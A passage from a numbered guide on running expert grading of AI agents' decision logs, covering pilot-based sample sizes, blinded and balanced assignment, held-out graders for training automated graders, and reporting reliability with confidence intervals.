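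5. **Choose the numbers from the pilot.** If single decisions matter, calculate how many experts each one needs. If the aim is to compare agents, recruit more experts before adding decisions, because a pilot with three experts can't show how much liking for an agent's style varies.
6. **Balance the main round.** Hide which agent produced each log and give every expert the same number of decisions from each agent. One grade is enough for most decisions in a comparison, but have two or three experts grade about a fifth of them, so that the team can still measure disagreement.
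7. **Set some experts aside if the grades will train an automated grader.** Use their grades only for testing.
8. **Publish more than the average.** Report the reliability of one grade and of the averages actually used, both with confidence intervals. Include the spread of grades, the results for any groups of experts who differ, how the team recruited the experts and what kind of research they do.
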